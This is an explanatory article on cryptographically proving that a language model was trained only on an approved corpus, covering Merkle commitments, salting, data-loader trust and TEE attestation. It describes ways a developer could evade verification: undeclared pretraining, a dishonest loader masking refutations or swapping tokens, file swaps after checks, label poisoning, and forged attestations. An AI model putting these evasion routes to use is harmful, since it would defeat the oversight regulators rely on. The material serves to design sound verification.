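# Proving that an AI model was trained only on approved data: membership and content

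## Two different claims about training data

A developer trains a large language model by running a program over a very large collection of documents. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. The choice of documents affects what the finished model can do, so governments, customers and competitors may want to know what the collection contained without relying on the developer's word. A developer can make claims about where the training data came from and claims about what the text means. Cryptography, the mathematics of securing and checking information, offers good tools for claims about origin, but it can't help with claims about meaning until somebody has stated exactly which meanings count.

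In a hypothetical case, a laboratory must show a regulator that it trained a model only on an approved corpus of 500 million documents, and that the corpus contains no hazardous biology text, such as working instructions for making a virus spread more easily. The regulator has reason to check, because a laboratory that had broken the rule would be unlikely to admit it. The laboratory wants to disclose as little as possible, because its documents, weights and methods are commercially valuable to competitors.

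### From documents to weights

The corpus is the full set of documents that the laboratory offers for training. A program called the data loader reads them, splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number, and assembles the tokens into sequences. Each sequence is one training example. A long document may fill many examples, and several short documents may share one. The loader passes the examples in batches to the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. For each batch, the training program measures how badly the model predicts the tokens, works out a small change to the weights that would reduce the error, and applies that change, which is called a weight update. A large run makes thousands or millions of updates, and the final weights depend on all of them.

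Reviewers approve documents but never handle the sequences of numbers that the model learns from, which are derived from those documents in several steps. No one can recover a full list of the training documents from the finished weights, so the laboratory has to draw its evidence from records and computations that the regulator can check.

### Hashes, provers and verifiers

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that takes data of any length and returns a short string called a digest. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015) explains that a digest lets someone detect whether a message has changed since the digest was computed. Changing one letter of a document will almost certainly change its digest. NIST, the United States agency that issues the standard, calls the standard's hash functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that produces a given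 digest, or to find two different messages with the same digest.

If the laboratory publishes a digest that depends on all 500 million documents, it cannot later present a different set of documents that matches the digest. A short published value that fixes data in this way is called a commitment. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) list two properties that a commitment should have: it should be binding, so that nobody can match it to different data, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash is binding but not fully hiding, because anyone who guesses a document can hash the guess and compare. Schemes that must hide the data mix in random bytes before hashing. Here, the commitment to the corpus is a Merkle root, r, which is the single hash at the top of a tree of hashes.

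The prover makes a claim and the verifier checks it. In the invented case, the laboratory is the prover and the regulator is the verifier. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, treats the prover as a "covert adversary", which would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. That is a sensible assumption for a company that could lose its reputation and licence, and it means the evidence has to hold up against a prover who has thought about how to fake it.

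People use the word "proof" for evidence of very different strength. In the strict sense, a proof is a procedure with two guarantees. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one. Balan and colleagues call these guarantees completeness and soundness. If soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, cryptographers call the procedure an argument, though in practice people call both proofs. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true, which would suit the laboratory well. The regulator would rely on mathematics and a checking program, and would not have to trust the machines that ran the training.

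An attestation gives less, since it is only a hardware-signed statement of which code was loaded on a machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how a machine builds an attestation in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the computer, that program measures the operating system before launching it, and so on upward. The checker compares the signed measurements with the values it expects, but it has to trust the bottom layer because nothing beneath measures it. An attestation could thus show the regulator that a particular data loader was running, provided the regulator trusts the chip, but not that the loader works as documented. However, Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally believe an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat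 a chip's attestation, and proposes physical inspections for that reason.

A membership inference attack is a statistical test of whether a given document was in a model's training data. It typically checks whether the finished model predicts the document suspiciously well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such tests cannot support an accusation that a commercial model was trained on a document. The accuser needs to know the false positive rate, which is how often the test would flag the document if the model had not been trained on it. Measuring that rate directly would require retraining the model many times without the document. Accusers usually compare the document with others published after the training data were collected instead, but newer documents differ in subject and vocabulary, so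 the model may predict them less well only because of their date.

Zhang and colleagues do describe sound tests, including one that uses planted random numbers. A news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article before posting it, and later ranks all possible numbers by how well the model predicts each. If the model never trained on the article, the chance that the true number ranks in the top k is at most k divided by the number of possibilities, so the chance that it ranks first is at most one in a billion. A first-place ranking is therefore strong evidence that the developer used the article. The laboratory in the invented case must instead show that it used nothing outside the corpus, and finding no trace of the documents that someone planted or chose to check provides no evidence about the others.

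### The claims in words and symbols

The corpus C contains N = 500 million documents, d₁, …, d_N, and r is their Merkle root. Let T be the stated transformation, the published procedure the data loader uses to turn documents into training examples. The laboratory declares n batches, B₁ to Bₙ, and presents final weights W*.

The membership claim is that every training example in every declared batch equals the stated transformation of some document under r:

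> For every t from 1 to n and every x in Bₜ, there is a document d under r such that x = T(d).

If one example combines several short documents, d is a list of documents, all under r. If a long document fills several examples, T also takes the position of the cut as an input. To check the claim for one example, the regulator needs to confirm that d lies under r, apply T to d, and confirm that the result matches x byte for byte. The check is exact because nobody has to interpret the text, but for the same reason it does not test what the regulator ultimately cares about. An example fails if it was made from a harmless document in which an employee corrected a spelling mistake after the laboratory published r, while an example made from a recipe for a dangerous pathogen passes if the recipe was already in the corpus when the laboratory published r.

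The exclusivity claim is that no other data influenced the weights. Write M for the settings of the run, including its random seed, and U for the procedure that performs one weight update. Then:

For every t from 1 to n, Wₜ = U(Wₜ₋₁, Bₜ, M), and Wₙ = W*. Neither the starting weights W₀ nor the settings M carry information from data outside C.

This claim is about the history of a computation. A regulator could check the whole membership claim without looking at the model, but would then know only that the declared batches came from the corpus. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, describes how a developer could exploit this gap by training first on a privately collected dataset and then on the trust's data. In the invented case, the laboratory would declare only the later phase. Every declared example would pass the membership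 check, and every declared update would be genuine. The breach would be that the starting weights, W₀, had already been trained on the private data, though the laboratory would present them as newly initialized. Shavit suggests preventing this by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

A reported sequence of training updates can pass verification at every step and still not be the one that produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets two requirements for a protocol that accepts a report only when the reported data match the data actually used. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect reported intermediate weights that could not have resulted from the stated training. Uniqueness means that the prover cannot find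 another dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights. A prover who already has the final weights has a motive to look for such a dataset, for example by composing artificial examples whose updates push the weights towards the final values, or by putting real examples in a convenient order. Fixing the corpus in advance rules out the artificial examples, since they would fail the membership check. The prover can still choose the order, unless it also commits to that before training.

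An exclusivity claim also covers only one set of weights. Shavit points out that a company that publishes hashed records of its training runs could still have trained other models that it did not disclose.

The content claim is that no document in the corpus belongs to the hazardous set H:

> For every i from 1 to N, dᵢ is not in H.

This is the simplest of the three in form. A program can carry out T and U and recompute r, but nobody has formally defined H, the set of "hazardous biology text", partly because the danger of a passage depends on what its reader already knows. The regulator may replace H with a definable set, such as all documents that contain a phrase from a fixed list. The laboratory can then prove that its corpus avoids the listed phrases, but this doesn't show how much hazardous text gets past the list, which biologists would have to assess.

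Including labels in the hashed data does not show that the labels are correct. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes cryptographic proofs of training that refer back to a commitment to the data. The commitment includes a licence and a source for each example, so nobody can change those labels later without detection. But if someone entered the wrong licence, the commitment preserves the mistake, as it would for an incorrect "not hazardous" label.

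The regulator needs all three claims. Let S be the set of documents that influenced W*. Membership and exclusivity together imply S ⊆ C, meaning that every document that influenced the model was in the corpus. The content claim is that C ∩ H = ∅, meaning that the corpus and the hazardous set have no document in common. Therefore S ∩ H = ∅, and no hazardous document influenced the model. The inference is valid, but its conclusion is only as secure as its weakest premise, and even a flawless cryptographic proof that S ⊆ C does not support the claim that C ∩ H = ∅.

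### Where the question arose

This form of the problem dates to two proposals from 2023. In one, Shavit asked how governments could verify that companies or other governments were following agreed rules on large training runs, using inspections of nuclear facilities as a model. In his framework, software built into each chip saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and logs a hash of the copy. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, which records the settings, the data in order and the weights at intermediate points. Inspectors use a register of chip owners to draw a random sample of chips. When they find a logged hash, the developer must produce a transcript that accounts for it, and the verifier reruns selected parts of the training to check whether the transcript is genuine.

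The scheme would need many inspectors, but not an impossible number. Shavit estimated that, in a world with ten million such chips, inspectors would need to make roughly 232,000 chip checks a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations within 30 days of its end. At a thousand checks each per year, that would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency employed 280 in 2021. Two weaknesses bear directly on exclusivity. Some chips would have to be exempt because no reliable method distinguishes training from other heavy computing, and Shavit acknowledged that a secure and efficient way to authenticate a transcript had not yet been found.

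Shavit lists several properties that a verifier could establish, including a content claim: whether a model's training text contains code for exploiting security flaws. Nearly all of his framework, however, serves to establish that the training transcript is authentic. Once that is established, the verifier examines the data or, to keep the data secret, runs checking programs on a computer cluster that both sides trust. The framework ensures that these programs check the right documents but leaves open how they would recognise an exploit.

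Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed in *Provably safe systems* that powerful hardware should refuse to run any code without a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification. They argue that finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a program of about 300 lines can check proofs across mainstream mathematics, so people could rely on a proof even if an untrusted AI system wrote it. One of the research problems they set is to prove "that learning and inference were correctly performed on specified data", which is close to the membership and exclusivity claims combined.

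Tegmark and Omohundro leave it to humans to write the specification, with help from AI. One objection is that work on provable safety is premature while nobody can formally specify "Don't harm humans". They reply that it can already achieve a great deal where the requirement is easy to specify, as in computer security. This reply holds for the origin of training data, since the formulas for membership and exclusivity take only a few lines. It doesn't hold for the content claim, because that claim still lacks a formal specification.

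Later assessments treat this kind of verification as unfinished but feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Balan and colleagues surveyed cryptographic methods for each stage of AI development and knew of no system that covered every stage from raw data to a model's answers. One gap they identify is the step where a developer turns raw documents into the training dataset.

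## What a Merkle commitment to a dataset fixes

A laboratory can use a Merkle tree to commit to its corpus of 500 million documents. It hashes each document separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. A regulator can then check one document against the root using only that document and a few hashes. Joining all the documents into one file and hashing the file would also be binding, but the regulator would need the entire corpus to check one document.

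### A tree over eight documents

In this example, a laboratory commits to a corpus of eight documents, d₁ to d₈, using a hash function H with 32-byte digests, such as SHA-256. The construction follows *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The laboratory puts a zero byte, written 0x00, in front of each document and hashes the result to get H(0x00 ‖ dᵢ), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end.

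> hᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ dᵢ), for i = 1 to 8

These eight hashes are the leaves of the tree. The laboratory then joins neighbouring hashes, puts a byte of value one in front, and hashes again, level by level:

> h₁₂ = H(0x01 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈
>
> h₁₂₃₄ = H(0x01 ‖ h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), and likewise h₅₆₇₈
>
> r = H(0x01 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

That makes fifteen hashes, and the laboratory publishes only the last one, r.

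Suppose the regulator now receives d₆ and wants to know whether it lies under r. The inclusion proof consists of three sibling hashes: h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The regulator computes:

> h₆ = H(0x00 ‖ d₆)
>
> h₅₆ = H(0x01 ‖ h₅ ‖ h₆)
>
> h₅₆₇₈ = H(0x01 ‖ h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈)
>
> r′ = H(0x01 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If r′ equals r, the document is in the tree. The regulator doesn't need to see the other seven documents or trust whoever supplied the siblings, because a wrong sibling would lead to a different root. The document's position determines which side each sibling goes on. Counted from zero, d₆ has index 5, or 101 in binary. Read from right to left, these digits give the side for each sibling in turn, with 1 for left and 0 for right.

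Each doubling of the corpus adds one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a proof for one document in a billion needs at most 30 sibling hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. For the laboratory's 500 million documents, it needs at most 29. A flat list of hashes would serve the same purpose, but the regulator would have to store 16 gigabytes of them. When the number of documents is not a power of two, Laurie and colleagues split the list at the largest power of two below that number, so the number of documents alone determines the tree's shape.

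### Binding

For a numbered list, binding means that each position can hold only one document. *Fortress* (2026) formally defines binding for a directory of usernames, and the definition applies directly to lists. A commitment is position-binding if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible chance of producing two different values for the same position that both pass the check against the same digest.

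A Merkle tree has this property as long as nobody can find a collision in H, meaning two different inputs with the same digest. If the laboratory could produce two different documents for position 6, each with a proof that ends in r, it would have found a collision. The two computations start from different documents and both end in r, so at some level the inputs to H must differ while the outputs agree. For a sound 32-byte hash, the best general method of finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

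This argument assumes that both computations have the same number of steps. The root alone does not reveal the depth of the tree, so the laboratory should publish N, the number of documents, alongside r.

### Hiding, and why leaves need a salt

Cryptographers define hiding with a game. An opponent names two datasets, and the committer secretly picks one and publishes its commitment. The commitment scheme is hiding if the opponent can do hardly better than chance at guessing which dataset was picked. A plain Merkle root is not hiding, and neither is any other plain hash.

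Inclusion proofs contain hashes of single documents or small groups of documents, which someone might be able to guess even though nobody could guess an entire corpus of 500 million. For example, the proof for d₆ contains h₅, so anyone who receives it can hash candidate texts and learn d₅ if one matches. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), a proposal from Germany's federal office for information security, states that hashes from intermediate levels leak no information about the training data, but this claim is too strong when the documents can be guessed.

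An attacker can more easily guess the data behind a hash when there are fewer candidates. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes logging hashes of the data that enter and leave a computer cluster, considers messages that contain a single token in a fixed template. An attacker can hash all 200,000 or so possible messages in advance and look up each published hash in the resulting table. The paper recommends putting at least five tokens in each message. Five arbitrary tokens allow about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations, but ordinary prose uses few of them, so an attacker can still guess a short or standard document.

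The remedy is to mix in random bytes, known as a salt, which the laboratory keeps secret:

> hᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ sᵢ ‖ dᵢ)

An attacker must now guess the salt as well as the text. *Proof in a Bottle* (2026), which concerns secrets split among several people, puts the chance of success for q attempts against a salt of k random bits at roughly q/2ᵏ, assuming the hash behaves like a random function. With a 128-bit salt, even 2⁸⁰ attempts would have only about a one in 280 trillion chance of success. *Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (2025) proves that an attacker who sees every hash in the tree and the salts of other documents still cannot tell what an unopened leaf contains. Each leaf needs its own salt. If the laboratory used one salt throughout, opening a single document would reveal that salt, and the attacker could resume guessing at all the others.

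To open a document, the laboratory reveals both dᵢ and sᵢ. It therefore has to store the salts, which take up about eight gigabytes at 16 bytes each. If it loses a salt, it can no longer prove that the corresponding document was in the corpus. Salting also prevents outsiders from checking for a document on their own. A novelist could search a published list of unsalted leaf hashes for her own book, but she needs the laboratory's cooperation if the leaves are salted.

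### Why leaves and inner nodes need different marks

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 in the formulas prevent the laboratory from passing off a document that no reviewer has read as part of the approved corpus. Without them, a leaf would be H(d) and an inner node would be H(left ‖ right). The laboratory could then choose a hazardous document a and any other document b, and put into the corpus a 64-byte file x that consists of H(a) ‖ H(b). A reviewer who opened x would see gibberish that looks like a checksum. The leaf for x would be H(H(a) ‖ H(b)), which is also the value of an inner node above a and b. After the review, the laboratory could present document a with an inclusion proof one hash longer than usual, and the computation would end in r.

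With these marks, the input for a leaf begins with 0x00 and that for an inner node with 0x01, so the two can have the same digest only if the laboratory finds a collision. Laurie and colleagues require the distinction for this reason. *BLS-MT-ZKP* (2024), a scheme for revealing selected parts of a digital credential, attributes the weakness to the tree's depth being hidden, and recommends either marking the inputs or limiting the tree's size. In *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data marketplaces, each leaf also includes its position number, so that no one can pass off a document as being at a different position.

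Not every published design includes these precautions. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes Merkle commitments for datasets that companies buy and sell, and its formulas for leaves and inner nodes contain no marks.

### One canonical form

A hash function takes bytes, and the same text can have several byte representations. A computer can store "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent. Windows and Unix programs end lines differently. A record can list its title and author in either order without changing its meaning. Each variation changes the digest, so an honest laboratory could fail its own check after copying its files to another system. To prevent this, the laboratory has to specify a canonical form, a rule that gives every record exactly one byte string. Xu and colleagues do this for model weights by fixing the order of the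 fields and rounding each number to eight decimal places, so their commitment cannot distinguish two sets of weights that differ only in the ninth decimal place. Similarly, if a rule standardized accents or spaces in documents, the commitment would not fix the original accents and spaces.

The rule must also give different records different byte strings. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* writes a leaf as H(x ‖ y ‖ meta), where x is an example, y its label and meta its metadata. Taken literally, this joins the example "ab" and the label "c" into the same string as the example "a" and the label "bc", so both records would have the same leaf. Storing each field's length before the field removes the ambiguity. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a system for certifying training runs, requires an encoding that gives different inputs different byte strings.

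### What to put in a leaf

The laboratory can make each leaf a document, a shard (a large file of many documents), or a training example (a packed token sequence as the model receives it). To compare these options, suppose the average document has 1,000 tokens and takes up 4,000 bytes, a shard holds 100,000 documents, and a training example has 4,096 tokens of four bytes each.

| Leaf | Number of leaves | Inclusion proof | Data needed to check one leaf |
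|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 500 million | 29 hashes, 928 bytes | 4 kilobytes |
| Shard | 5,000 | 13 hashes, 416 bytes | 400 megabytes |
| Token sequence | about 122 million | 27 hashes, 864 bytes | 16 kilobytes |

Documents are the natural choice of leaf for a review because a reviewer can read one and the laboratory can open one without disclosing others. Shards suit the storage system and make the tree small, but the laboratory must hand over 100,000 documents to open one. It can avoid this by building a small tree over the documents in each shard and using that tree's root as the shard's leaf.

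Token sequences come closest to what the model learns from. If the laboratory commits to them, the regulator can compare a training example directly with a leaf, without rerunning the transformation T. However, the sequences depend on a particular tokenizer and sequence length, and a reviewer would find parts of unrelated documents next to each other. Someone would still have to show that the data loader built the sequences from the approved documents.

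Liu and Sharma commit to batches of tokens as training proceeds and add a way to search them. Alongside a secure hash of each batch, they record a fast polynomial hash of every run of L consecutive tokens:

> t₁aᴸ⁻¹ + t₂aᴸ⁻² + … + t_L mod p

Here t₁ to t_L are the token numbers, a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. Anyone with a copy of a passage can compute the same value and look for it in the record, wherever the batch boundaries fell. Their public leaderboard compares these values with known corpora to identify the source of a match. They deliberately rely on the values being guessable, which salts would prevent. The secure hash is needed to make the commitment binding, because someone who knows a and p can easily construct collisions in the polynomial hash.

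Leaves can also carry metadata. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the metadata include the source, the licence and a digest of the preprocessing, so the laboratory cannot later claim to have cleaned a text differently. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) builds a tree over sound recordings of road traffic. Each leaf covers an identifier, a label such as "truck", a hash of the recording, and a hash of the features that a program extracted from it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) records similar facts about a whole dataset in a signed statement that lists its identifiers, versions, digests and sampling policies. A single statement is simpler to manage, but it cannot record different licences for two documents in the same dataset.

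A Merkle commitment fixes the content of a dataset only if the leaves contain the data or a hash of the data. Xu and colleagues describe a training record in which the dataset root is computed from document identifiers. Unless an identifier is a hash of its document, the developer can replace the document's text without changing the root.

### Publishing the root before training

If the laboratory computed the Merkle root r after training, it could add every document it had used, approved or not, to the corpus, and every training example would then pass the membership check. Publishing r before training prevents both this and the use of artificial examples, because the laboratory would have to predict what it would later need.

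Several designs commit to the dataset before training starts. *OVIG* (2026) is a scheme for checking training that a model's owner has outsourced. The owner puts the Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial model on a blockchain before the contractor starts work, and publishes the random seeds and data order directly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* lets a notary record the dataset commitment and hashes of the starting weights and training policy in advance. In Dahme's pipeline, the training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result does not match the committed root.

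A dated root shows only that the corpus was fixed by that date, so the regulator needs separate evidence that training began later. One option is to derive the run's random seed from the root r, because nobody can compute that seed before fixing the corpus. The laboratory could still publish many roots in advance and later pick the most convenient one, so the published entry should assign one root to one named run.

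Where the laboratory publishes r also matters, because it could send one root to the regulator and another to a customer. A public append-only log makes this harder. Laurie and colleagues designed theirs for website certificates but note that the mechanism works for any binary data, which would include Merkle roots of corpora. The log is a Merkle tree whose operator only adds leaves, and a short consistency proof lets anyone check that earlier entries have not changed. Suppose a log had four entries and the root h₁₂₃₄, and later has eight entries and the root h₁₂₃₄₅₆₇₈. The proof is the single hash h₅₆₇₈. The checker computes H(0x01 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈), and if the result is h₁₂₃₄₅₆₇₈, the first four entries have not changed. In a log of a million entries, the proof has at most 21 hashes. The documents stay private because the log contains only their root.

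A dishonest log operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, so Laurie and colleagues say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the first version of the specification, was more confident and called the logs "untrusted", because people can detect a split by comparing roots and consistency proofs. The two positions are compatible, but the regulator and the customer can detect a split only if they compare what they received.

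### Hard cases

Changing one character in d₆ changes every hash on the path up to r, but no one can tell from the new digests whether the edit corrected a comma or multiplied a dose by ten. This sensitivity protects the approved corpus, but it makes digests a poor way to ban documents. If a regulator circulated the digests of known hazardous texts, a developer could add a space to each text and none of the digests would match.

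A Merkle tree commits to a list, so the same document can appear more than once, for example at positions 6 and 7,000,000. Each copy has a valid inclusion proof, and neither proof reveals the other copy. Duplicates affect training because the model sees a repeated document more often. The regulator could count copies from a full list of unsalted leaf hashes, since identical documents have identical hashes, but salting each leaf separately hides the matches. Because an ordinary inclusion proof covers only one position, it also cannot show that a document is absent from the list. Proving absence requires a sorted tree.

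A careless construction can make the length of the list ambiguous. When a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes, Xu and colleagues duplicate the last one. A corpus of three documents a, b, c then has the same root as a corpus of four documents a, b, c, c. The splitting rule in *Certificate Transparency* avoids this ambiguity because it never copies a node.

If someone tags a pirated textbook "public domain" before the laboratory builds the tree, the root commits the laboratory to the false tag. This has some value as evidence, because the laboratory cannot correct the tag without detection once an investigation starts.

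To test the effect of false labels, Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars in a collection of about 9,600 recordings. The resulting model mistook 95.7 per cent of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy was 87.6 per cent, the same as without the attack. The Merkle check would stop training if someone changed those labels after the laboratory had fixed the root. But Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised annotation company, which supplies its labels before the tree is built, so the root would cover the false labels and the check would pass.

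A laboratory could fill 500 million files with random bytes and build a Merkle tree over them. The root would be valid and every inclusion proof would work, even though the corpus contained no meaningful text. The laboratory could even publish 32 random bytes as its root with no corpus at all, and nobody would notice until they asked for an inclusion proof. The regulator can guard against missing documents by asking the laboratory to open positions that the regulator picks at random. If one per cent of the positions were empty, 300 such requests would have only about a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. The laboratory could still open every random file correctly, so someone would have to inspect the files' contents to detect them.

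Berghoff notes the same limit in his own scheme, which combines a signed hash tree with repeated training steps. The scheme can confirm which data a developer used, but it cannot show whether someone had already manipulated those data, which he leaves to separate detection methods. Publishing the root r with the number of documents and the leaf format fixes which data the laboratory committed to, because it can later open each position only to the byte string it fixed when it computed r. The calculation does not depend on whether that string is true or legal, or on what it means.

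## The data loader as a trusted component

An inclusion proof checks the bytes that the laboratory hashed, but the accelerators receive batches of token numbers that the data loader makes from those bytes. The regulator can use the Merkle root r to check what the model was trained on only if someone can connect each batch to the documents under r. A loader that is faulty or designed to deceive can break that connection.

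### One document on its way to the accelerator

Suppose a compressed shard contains a 4,000-byte article whose leaf is the hash of the uncompressed bytes. The loader processes the article in eight steps. Laboratories vary the order and often run the early steps once and store the result.

| Step | What the loader does | Do the bytes still match the leaf? | What a dishonest loader could do |
|---|---|---|---|
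| Read | Finds the article and decompresses it | Yes | Open a different file |
| Decode | Turns bytes into characters | Only if encoding them again restores every byte | Drop characters as invalid |
| Clean | Strips menus, markup and repeated lines | No | Delete or insert a sentence |
| Tokenise | Replaces the text with token numbers | No | Swap some of the numbers |
| Pack | Joins the tokens with other documents to fill 4,096 places | No | Build new text from fragments |
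| Shuffle | Sets the order of the examples | No | Arrange the examples for effect |
| Weight | Sets how often each source appears | No | Repeat one document thousands of times |
| Mask | Marks tokens whose prediction errors don't count | No | Hide half of an argument |

The laboratory could avoid the break at the cleaning step by cleaning the text before committing to it. The reviewers should also read the cleaned version. The later steps would still make the training example differ from the leaf.

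The stated transformation T has to fix where packing cuts documents and which documents follow one another. If T lets the loader cut anywhere, the loader can take one word from each of many approved documents and assemble any text, and every fragment will pass the membership check.

Developers have good reasons to use masks, such as training a chatbot on the answers in a conversation but not on the questions. But if an approved article quotes a false claim and then refutes it, the loader could mask the refutation. The model would then learn to predict only the false claim, although every token in the example comes from the article.

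Dahme rates the stages of his audio pipeline by how much damage an attacker could do at each. His model learns from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. He rates the code that draws them as highly exposed to backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A tokenizer has the same role in a text pipeline. Dahme proposes that each stage sign its output before the next stage uses it. This stops tampering between stages, but a compromised stage can still sign bad output.

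### Three remedies and their costs

The laboratory can finish all the preparation before training and build a second Merkle tree over the packed token sequences and their masks. For the corpus of 500 million documents, this tree has about 122 million leaves and covers about two terabytes of tokens, roughly as much as the text. A mask with one bit per token adds 512 bytes to each leaf, or about 62 gigabytes in all. During training, a program only has to hash each sequence and check it against the new tree's root.

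Storage costs little, but each change of tokenizer or sequence length requires a new tree, and someone still has to show that the sequences came from the approved documents. The regulator could rerun T on the whole corpus with far less compute than training, but it would need to see all the documents. Spot checks disclose less but can miss a small fraud. If 1,000 of the 122 million sequences were false, 300 random checks would have about a 1 in 400 chance of finding one.

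Alternatively, the laboratory could use a zero-knowledge proof to show the regulator that x = T(d) for some document d under r, without revealing d. It would have to express every cleaning rule and tokenizer step as equations and choose a hash function suited to the proof system. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses such a hash, because an ordinary one forces the prover to break numbers into individual bits, which takes a lot of computation. However, this scheme does not prove the transformation. Each leaf includes a digest of the preprocessing code, and the proof shows that the digest is on the approved list, but not that the code produced the example.

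The third remedy is a small loader that the regulator trusts. It takes a document and its inclusion proof and recomputes the root. If the result equals r, it applies T and passes the tokens on; otherwise it stops. SHA-256 processes input in 64-byte blocks, so hashing a 4,000-byte document takes 63 blocks. The 29 hashes on the path to the root take another 58, which nearly doubles the hashing. The sibling hashes add 928 bytes per document, or 464 gigabytes for one pass through the corpus. The added expense is small for a laboratory that can pay for a large training run. Giving the regulator reason to trust the loader is harder.

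### What the regulator has to trust

The trusted computing base of a guarantee is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the loader, it includes the loader's own code, the libraries that decompress and tokenise text, the processor, and the keys the manufacturer uses to vouch for the processor. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that a trusted computing base must be very small to leave attackers few enough openings. He thinks secure hardware is feasible for tasks as simple as comparing bits or reading file headers.

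Checking a hash is about that simple, but tokenising text in a hundred languages is more complicated. The laboratory can therefore combine the first and third remedies. If it commits to packed sequences, the loader that runs during training needs only a hash function and a comparison. The tokeniser runs earlier, and the regulator can check its output without delaying the training run.

The loader also needs protection from the rest of the machine. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data even from the operating system. A TEE can produce an attestation, which includes a signed hash of the program it is running. The regulator can compare this hash with that of a loader whose source code it has read. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* puts its sampler and the software that records training inside a TEE, which added 3 to 6 per cent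 to the running time.

A loader whose hash matches the approved program can still be flawed. Suppose it reads a document, checks its inclusion proof, and then reads the file again to tokenise it. Someone who controls the disk can supply the approved document the first time and a different one the second time. The attestation would still be genuine, because the regulator approved this program. A correct loader would keep the checked copy in protected memory and tokenise that copy.

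The attestation also doesn't show that the loader is the accelerators' only source of data. Another program on the same machine might send them data, or the laboratory might run the attested loader on one machine and train the model on another. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* described a related weakness found by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues: a client can verify a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

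Newer hardware closes some of the other routes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes machines in which the processor and the accelerators each produce an attestation report. The links between these chips carry only encrypted data, and an accelerator releases its keys only after the reports pass verification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could run programs only inside a TEE, so that no unprotected program could run alongside the loader. The paper adds that trusted output from a single chip may not give auditors enough information, since large training runs use many chips.

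*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise identifies scale as the central limitation. It says TEEs might verify the absence of a prohibited dataset, but considers them better suited to tasks on one accelerator than to whole frontier runs. This was partly because TEEs did not support several accelerators at once, but the Blackwell machines now do so within a single system. A frontier run still needs many such systems, and the regulator would have to account for all of them.

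The trusted part can also check the accelerators' work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design for training with mathematical privacy guarantees, in which a small program inside a TEE holds the model's weights and the source of randomness. The program sends the heavy calculations to an untrusted accelerator and recomputes a random selection of the results. If the accelerator used other data for a selected result, its answer would not match the program's. If the program rechecked 1 per cent of results, a single false one would go undetected 99 times out of 100, so this method is better suited to catching cheating that takes many steps.

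### Weaknesses in attestation hardware

All of this assumes that nobody can forge an attestation, but researchers showed several times in 2025 and 2026 that someone who controls the machine can. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker needs control of the operating system and about three minutes with the hardware. Researchers have also used keys taken from fully updated machines to run accelerator work outside the protected environment while still passing NVIDIA's check.

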